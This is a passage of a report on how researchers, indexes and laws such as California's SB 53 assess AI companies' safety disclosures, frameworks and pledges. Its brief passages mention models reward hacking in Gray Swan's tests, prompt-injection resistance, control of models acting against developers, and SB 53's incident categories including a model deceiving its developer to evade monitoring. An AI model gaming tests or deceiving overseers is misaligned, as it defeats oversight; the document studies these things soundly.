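Although Writer's overall score is twice OpenAI's, OpenAI disclosed more about risks and safeguards. IBM leads, but it told the researchers that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, while the largest developers spend billions on computing power. A company that isn't competing at the frontier probably gives away less by describing how it works.

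Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of frontier AI, and all five ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. They have no evidence that the Forum coordinated its members' answers. Their explanation is conjecture, but it fits the earlier example of firms that disclose only while the gain in reputation outweighs the drawbacks. It also fits the results for the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses. They averaged 68, perhaps because a business that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and asks harder questions.

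Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) looks more closely at what happens after models are released. It reviews more than 150 documents to assess 13 organisations on four practices: sharing usage data, supporting research on social effects, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing user feedback. The leading organisations made significant progress on sharing usage data and moderate progress on the other three practices. The remaining organisations made only limited progress on reporting incidents.

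Partnership on AI says the public has more information than ever on how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies report child sexual abuse material, but the extent of most other misuse is unknown. The organisation also warns that companies and lawmakers increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't build public trust by itself.

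### Scoring safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by SaferAI researchers, scores companies' promises rather than their disclosures. It compares twelve companies' frameworks with 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the people who make the decisions.

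One criterion is whether the company says how much risk it will accept, for example as a number of deaths from a biological or chemical attack. Scores on each criterion range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A promise that the company "will" do something scores higher than a statement that it "may consider" it.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, as the paper discloses. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

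These low scores don't mean what they would in an exam, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that no AI company meets. They calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copies the best existing promise on every criterion. Suppose there were two criteria, and Brackwater scored 75% on the first and 10% on the second while a rival scored the reverse. Each would average 42.5%, but a company that copied the better promise each time would score 75%. For the twelve real frameworks, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median, so companies could improve a lot by adopting promises that competitors have already made.

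The commonest gaps were these:

- No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that nobody has yet listed.
- Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity.
- Plans for keeping control of a model that acts against its developer's wishes mostly described research the company hoped to do.
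- The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

A high score would show only that a company had written down the right kinds of promises. The criteria don't test whether the promises are any good, so a company can earn credit for a danger threshold that is far too high. They also don't test whether the company keeps its promises. xAI's framework said the company would share its evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card.

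Rankings also depend on what the scorers count, so two that disagree can both be right. AI Lab Watch, a website that rates developers on a wider range of safety work, including what they do outside their frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The SaferAI researchers, who scored only the frameworks, put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework made more definite promises about modelling threats and monitoring models after release.

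### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to red-team their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to tackle society's greatest challenges. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

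In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence of each in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The mean score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

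All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared private information about risks with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so it doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public, and a company may have good reasons not to describe, for example, how it protects its model weights. According to the paper's abstract, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on weight security and the average score was 17%, but the average in the results section is 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which is listed among the zeros in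 the introduction but gets full marks in the detailed table.

A point can be as misleading as a zero, because companies can get one without doing anything. The commitment on AI-generated content had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. That gave them four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points. Among the eight companies that do make image or audio models, the average was 84%.

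The wording of the commitments also caused problems. For example, companies promised to protect children without specifying what would be enough. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta earned the point by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of their decisions, and the researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording.

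Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the commitments had changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the commitments were closer to what it was already doing. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge, partly to show what they did because of it.

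The July version was also limited to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that stayed just behind the leaders could therefore have ignored the commitments without breaking them. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best existing model.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists the signatories, which included Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Each company would set out in its framework which risks it considered intolerable. In an extreme case, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't reduce the risk enough.

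The SaferAI study has the best record of who complied. It lists the twelve companies with frameworks and six others that promised one and never published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Four of these 18 companies were not among the original 16. Of the original 16, ten published frameworks, four did not, and IBM and Samsung appear on neither list.

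Outsiders can easily check whether a company published the framework it promised, but it's much harder to find out whether the company would hold back a dangerous model. They would need to know what level of risk the company had ruled out, what its tests found and how well its safeguards worked. Every framework scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk, so most of these promises are too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke them.

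### Pledges to pause

Most of the frameworks use discretionary language about their most important decisions, including whether to stop development, and don't make clear who has the final say. Under some, companies also judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. If every company does that, each can lower its standards because another has, even though nobody has become safer.

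Companies can also weaken a promise by revising it. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber capabilities. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained those thresholds. This doesn't prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4's results, but someone who read only the final version wouldn't know to ask why the thresholds were removed. SaferAI researchers found that companies sometimes weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and recommended that companies keep a log of changes.

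Anthropic's case matters more because its framework had the highest score. The SaferAI researchers scored version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it released version 3.0, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

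The reason was competitive, as the headline indicates. There is a serious argument for the change. If Brackwater stops work for six months and an equally capable but more careless rival continues, the world still gets the dangerous model, but from the more careless company. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public capabilities, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. An honest statement that Anthropic won't stop alone may also be more useful to governments than a promise it would abandon under pressure.

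The argument against the new condition is that a pledge to pause was supposed to hold even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by slowing down, but the new condition removes the promise in close races, where the models predict companies will be least cautious. The change may also make other companies less likely to pause, because a rival that might have matched Anthropic's pause now has less reason to expect one.

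The new condition is also hard for outsiders to check. Public rankings leave out unreleased models, so Anthropic would largely be judging its own lead.

A document score would probably fall after a revision like this, since firm commitments score higher than conditional ones. The drop would correctly reflect a weaker promise, but it would not show whether the company had become less careful, because nobody knows whether it would have kept the old promise.

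### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 King Charles III hosted AI executives at Buckingham Palace to launch ten principles, named after the Scottish house where he had first gathered industry leaders in September. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia sent representatives. Under the principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must stay in control of it, according to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*.

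The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the principles after months of confidential discussions. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles don't aim to prescribe a system of regulation. The companies helped draft them, but none has formally signed them or has to report on its progress, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, but it does provide for outside auditors.

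The principles have the same main weakness that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments. A scorer could turn "transparent by design" into a list of indicators, but the companies could reasonably object that they never agreed to that list. A few principles are more specific, such as the one requiring that decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty remain genuinely human. Even then, if the companies don't report on their conduct, outsiders would have to find violations themselves.

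### Can the scores be trusted?

The same company can look excellent in one study and poor in another. The table gives the main results for eight companies.

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 (out of 100) | Safety framework | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Not scored | 53% |
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | 80% |
| Google | 41 | 20% | 77% |
| Amazon | 39 | 18% | 67% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | 83% |
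| Meta | 31 | 21% | 67% |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | Did not sign |
| Microsoft | Declined to take part | 18% | 73% |

OpenAI did well on the White House commitments largely because those indicators gave credit for a minimum effort, while the framework criteria describe what a mature, dangerous industry would do. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Transparency also shouldn't be treated as safety. IBM is the most transparent company in the index, but it isn't among the twelve that SaferAI credits with publishing a safety framework.

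Scores can also miss good practice. In Wang and colleagues' study, most companies published nothing adequate on how they protect model weights. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their measures against theft, some of them because the index's researchers had asked. The two studies cover different companies and assess slightly different things, but some companies that scored zero in the earlier study probably had security measures they hadn't published.

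Companies can raise a score without becoming much more open. For the 2025 index, the researchers gave companies sample answers, and IBM followed their format in almost every reply. This makes answers easier to compare, but the score then partly measures how much effort a company puts into filling in the form. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 54 on average, and those that declined scored 25. On six indicators that depend on material anyone can find, such as open weights or a change log, the averages were much closer, at 4.6 and 3.5 points. The companies that declined do seem less open, but not by as much as the overall scores suggest.

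Some rules let companies earn points without disclosing the information itself. A company that rents its computers may not know how much energy its training run used. The 2025 index gives it the point if it says it doesn't know and names the supplier that does. This is fair to small companies, but the public still doesn't get the figure, and a company could keep the point by never asking its supplier.

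The simplest way for a company to avoid a low score is not to take part. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined to join the 2025 index and received no score. xAI also sent no report, but the researchers considered it too important to leave out, so they scored it anyway, and it came joint last. A reader who sees only the published table could easily assume that the missing companies had nothing to hide, much as diners in Los Angeles seem to have excused restaurants that showed no grade card.

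## Questionnaires and expert grades

A score based on published documents can't cover what a company keeps private, and it rarely shows whether the company's plans are good. Outsiders can ask the company for the missing information and ask experts to judge the quality of its practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, does both in its AI Safety Index. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a questionnaire for the G7 but doesn't grade the answers.

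### How the AI Safety Index works

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. The institute chose them mainly by how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, and by whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Reviewers judge the companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

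| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers consider, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, analyses, reduces and governs risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people |
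| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for the model's behaviour, voluntary pledges, positions on AI laws |

The institute's staff collect evidence from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also send each company a survey with 16 questions on whistleblowing, six on outside testing, three on internal deployment and nine on safety practices and teams. Companies can skip questions, and the institute publishes the answers in full.

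The institute picks the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. The seven reviewers in July 2026 were volunteers, most of them professors. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China. The reviewers received the evidence for each domain, the survey answers, a summary of relevant laws and a description of what each grade means.

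A reviewer gives each company one letter grade per domain and decides how much each indicator counts. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0, with steps of about 0.3 for plus and minus. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

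### Results since 2024

The first edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in November 2024, graded six companies. The July 2025 edition graded seven, and *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported the main change in the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ranked first, second and third since then. The December 2025 edition (*AI Safety Index*, 2025) added Alibaba Cloud, and the latest edition added Mistral.

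| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Grade in July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | D− | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | D− | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | F | No |
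| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | | F | No |

The changes for the top three are too small to mean much. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers a company from a B to a C, the company's overall score falls by 0.03, as much as OpenAI's did. Two of the eight reviewers from December also left the panel, and one new reviewer joined. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the domain on current harms.

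The letter grades exaggerate some differences. The institute appears to round down, so OpenAI went from a C+ to a C when its score fell by 0.03 (the text of the 2026 edition still gives it a C+). xAI got an F because its score of 0.65 was just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. Rounding to the nearest grade would give Anthropic a B− and leave Mistral as the only company with an F.

Small changes in the panel could not easily explain how much four companies' grades moved. Meta published a fuller safety framework and answered the survey for the first time, but its grade for current harms fell from D+ to D−. Z.ai fell from D+ to F for risk assessment and from D to F for governance, but rose from D to C− for current harms. DeepSeek scored lower in four of the six domains. xAI already had an F for current harms in December, so most of its fall came from other domains, especially governance, which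 fell from D to F, and information sharing, which fell from C to D.

Existential safety has been the weakest domain throughout. In December, for the second edition in a row, no company scored above a D, and in July Anthropic and OpenAI reached a D+. The reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at the top three companies, which scored higher than the rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. They also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their pledges to pause.

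### What the companies' answers added

In July 2025, only OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) answered the survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined them in December. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part "for the first time", but three of them had taken part before. The total was still five in 2026, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out.

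The most useful answer in 2026 came from OpenAI, the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal deployment. It wrote that this testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI also answered that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. A reader of the company's system cards could easily have missed both of these unflattering facts.

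The companies' answers on whistleblowing differ in ways that a yes-or-no indicator would not capture. OpenAI and Anthropic have public policies, while Meta's full policy is internal, with a summary in its code of conduct. Anthropic and Meta answered that their policies cover misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators or the public. OpenAI didn't tick that option, and it left former employees off its list of people protected from retaliation. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped these questions by reporting that nothing had changed since the year before.

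A company can draw criticism by answering candidly. After OpenAI answered a question about internal use, the institute recommended that it assess the risks before broad internal use instead of afterwards. A company that left the question blank gave reviewers less to criticise. The institute tries to discourage silence by counting survey participation as one of its 37 indicators, but a company with something serious to hide could still do better by skipping a question.

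A company could also exaggerate. Anthropic and Meta reported that most measures in their safety frameworks were fully in operation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind described theirs as in progress. Meta may have been further along than OpenAI, or it may have judged itself more generously. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume companies' official reports are true.

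### Agreement and weights

An average grade may hide wide disagreement among reviewers, which can be the most important information. Suppose three reviewers give Brackwater's risk assessment a B, a C and an F, and all three give a competitor's a C−. The two companies' averages are nearly the same (1.67 and 1.7 on a 4-point scale), although one reviewer thinks Brackwater is doing well and another thinks it is failing.

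The institute keeps individual grades confidential and, unlike the transparency index, reports no measure of agreement among reviewers. Confidentiality may help reviewers be frank, but the institute could publish the spread of grades without naming anyone.

The written comments show at least one disagreement among reviewers. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral disclosed almost nothing about whistleblowing. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation. The lack of reports could mean that employees are content or that they are afraid to speak.

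Reviewers who choose their own weights can count a weak plan for controlling advanced AI more heavily than a missing watermark, which is an advantage over the transparency index, where every indicator is worth one point. The drawback is that two reviewers can give the same grade for different reasons. Each domain has a fixed weight of one-sixth, so the ten indicators on information sharing together count as much as the four on existential safety.

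### Openness or conduct?

The five companies that answered the 2026 survey ranked in the top five, and the four that didn't ranked last. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but reviewers may also be rewarding openness itself.

Dropping the domain on information sharing would leave the ranking unchanged, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap places. But openness also affects the other domains, because reviewers can't credit Brackwater for a test it never mentions. The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice.

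The current harms domain depends least on what companies write about themselves, since much of its evidence comes from benchmarks and reported incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a C− there, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta's D−. In risk assessment, where reviewers rely on published tests, both Chinese companies got an F, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+. Part of the gap between the Chinese companies and the leaders therefore probably reflects how much each company discloses. Benchmarks can't show how large that part is, because they don't measure whether a company could control a more dangerous model.

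Newer evidence on model behaviour only partly matches the ranking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from tests that the safety startup Gray Swan ran itself. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places for avoiding reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7. But two other Google models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they process. These tests measure models, not companies' precautions, so they can't replace the grades.

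Mistral rejects the method. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Index penalises open models, because businesses that download Mistral's models can add the safety controls they need. It argued that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding privately what is safe.

Outsiders can learn things by examining open weights that a closed company withholds, and the Index may give too little credit for this. But customers who can add safeguards to an open model can also remove them. Z.ai also releases open models, and it scored more than twice as high as Mistral. Releasing weights also does not prevent Mistral from publishing the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

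### The publisher's own positions

The Future of Life Institute is an advocate in AI policy debates rather than a neutral observer. It promotes a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a ban on developing AI far beyond human ability until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. Its December 2026 legislative proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, would require independent testing before companies use or release dangerous systems and would ban the most dangerous ones.

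These positions affect the Index directly. Endorsing the Superintelligence Statement is one of the ten indicators for information sharing, and answering the institute's survey is another. To get an A in that domain, a company must also advocate stronger safety standards in public and to legislators. A company that disclosed everything but argued against a particular safety bill could therefore lose marks for information sharing.

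The effect on the ranking is probably small. Z.ai got a D for information sharing even though it had answered the survey and was the only company whose chief executive had signed the statement. Reviewers can ignore either indicator.

Reviewers' own views are more likely to affect how low the grades are than how the companies rank. Axios points out that several reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. Two also lead advocacy groups, Sneha Revanur at Encode and David Krueger at Evitable, which he founded. In the existential safety domain, one reviewer objected to relying on interpretability (research into a model's internal workings) because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. A panel with more faith in interpretability might rank Anthropic the same but give it a B. The ranking is therefore better supported than the claim that no company deserves more than a C+.

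### Companies under Chinese rules

Companies in China have fewer voluntary pledges, partly because the government imposes requirements on them. National rules require them to label AI-generated content and assess a service's security before launch, and violations can bring fines of up to 5% of turnover. Officially voluntary standards often become compulsory in practice because regulators refer to them when judging compliance. The Future of Life Institute therefore gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law for each domain.

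The summary leaves open how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law. In December 2025 reviewers praised several practices that Chinese rules require. In July 2026 the institute wrote that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected their regulatory environment rather than their own leadership. It also called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" towards existential risk.

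A precaution required by law should still count when judging how safely a company works, but it reveals little about what the company would do without the law. The Index mixes these two judgments, including for Western companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and others published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, and reviewers still gave them credit.

But legal duties can't explain all of the low grades. China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers the most extreme risks of frontier AI, so a Chinese company that only follows the law may never assess them. If the company hasn't published its own framework, reviewers have little reason to assume it assesses those risks.

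### The Hiroshima Process questionnaire

The G7 countries began the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit in Japan and adopted a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework to go with it. Organisations answer 39 mostly open questions and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover:

- finding and evaluating risks
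- managing risks and securing information
- reporting on what AI systems can and can't do
- governance and incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- safety research
- benefits to society

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), written for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines the first round of reporting. It covers all 24 reports that organisations had sent by late November 2025. Japanese organisations sent nine of them and American ones seven. Germany and Canada accounted for two apiece, and South Korea, Romania, Israel and Denmark for a single report each. Most of the participants are not frontier developers, and three have fewer than ten employees.

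Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed reports under the framework. Meta, xAI and Mistral were eligible but had not filed one by June 2026. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud weren't eligible, because the framework is open only to organisations from countries that belong to the OECD or a related AI partnership, or have adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the framework filed a report.

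Bogen and colleagues also received 110 responses to a survey of people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. They found that writing a report can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, notice gaps and bring scattered policies together. Business customers can use the reports to question a supplier about its risk controls. The researchers recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels. Their evidence is mostly what people told them, and it doesn't measure whether anyone's practices became safer.

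Comparing the reports is much harder. They range from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as users of other companies' AI. If Brackwater describes how its board oversees risk and a competitor describes tests of one model, a reader can't tell which company is more careful.

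Many of the questions ask whether an organisation does something, not how, which invites vague answers. Organisations described red teaming but rarely gave error rates or other results, and most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Some large developers mainly linked to their own documents. Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most scrutiny, which have the resources to give more detail, may give less. Links also make it hard to track changes, because a company can edit the page after filing its report.

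They recommend a set of minimum answers, some numerical questions, and a note of which parts an outside auditor has checked. Governments and large customers could also count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI. But stricter questions might drive some participants away. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and met objections when they proposed ranking or scoring the reports.

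Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon's cloud division by the time it was published. The study discloses both facts and is still fairly critical of large developers.

### Graders and scorers compared

Expert graders and indicator scorers broadly agree on five large developers:

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's score for its framework, 2025 | Transparency index, 2025 |
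|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 46 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 41 (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 31 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | 14 |

Anthropic leads and xAI comes last on all three measures. The methods share evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks, and SaferAI's staff supplied the material behind those indicators. The reviewers assign the grades themselves.

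Google scores higher than OpenAI in the transparency index because that index covers subjects the AI Safety Index mostly leaves out, such as compute. On risks and safeguards, which both indexes cover, Wan and colleagues also score OpenAI well above Google.

The disagreement over Google DeepMind and Meta is more revealing, because SaferAI and the Index's reviewers judged the same kind of document with related criteria. SaferAI scored Meta's framework one percentage point above Google DeepMind's. In December 2025 the Index's reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework a C+ and Meta's a D+.

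SaferAI put Meta ahead because its promises were more definite, but did not test whether its danger thresholds were sensible, so a clear promise to act too late could still earn points. The Index's reviewers could consider whether the thresholds were sensible and give such a promise a poor grade. They noted that Meta was the only company to define its thresholds by the outcome it wanted to prevent, but thought its threshold for acting was too high. They also found it unclear who at Meta would make the decision.

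That probably explains part of the difference, but reputation may also have played a part. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, and Google DeepMind has a much longer record of safety research than Meta. Companies also revise their frameworks, so SaferAI and the panel may have read different versions. By July 2026 Meta had published a more detailed framework and risen to a C−, while Google DeepMind had slipped to a C. This brought the panel's grades much closer to SaferAI's near-tie.

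## Reports required by law

The US government briefly imposed a reporting duty on frontier AI developers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. The duty applied to companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

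These companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training runs, who held the model's weights, how they protected the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. The threshold was 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do in 16-bit arithmetic, so Brackwater's building in Texas would have been right at the threshold.

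The reports went only to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make them quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule took effect. States have since passed their own reporting laws. California's, which came first, doesn't require anyone to disclose where their chips are, so the public and the state still depend on satellite images and permits to find out.

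### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

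The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
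- evading the control of its developer or user

A large developer must publish a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. This is close to the change log that SaferAI's researchers wanted.

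Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report contains little more than the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in a system card. The duty applies only when a company makes a model available to others, and lending it to an outside evaluator doesn't count.

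Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses in-house. This information goes only to the state. An earlier version of the bill would have made such assessments public, but late amendments removed that provision, according to an analysis on file with the California Legislature.

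Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
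- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last kind covers near misses. Members of the public can report incidents too, but Cal OES doesn't have to review their reports. California's public records law doesn't apply to developers' incident reports or internal-use summaries, though the state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must write an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed.

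SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years, but doesn't have to send it to anyone.

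SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but the new protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a violation has to rely on California's older whistleblower law. An earlier version of the bill also covered contractors, but lawmakers removed them.

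Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The late amendments lowered that maximum from $10 million. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause for failing to do so.

SB 53 is modest compared with the four proposals Ball and Kokotajlo made in 2024. It protects some whistleblowers and requires summaries of risk assessments, though not full safety cases. It doesn't require a company to announce a new capability before release or to publish the principles it trains a model to follow.

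### SB 53's first year

The leading developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the law. SB 53 made publication mandatory and the promises in those frameworks enforceable. Releasing a model without a model card, as happened with Grok 4, would now probably be illegal.

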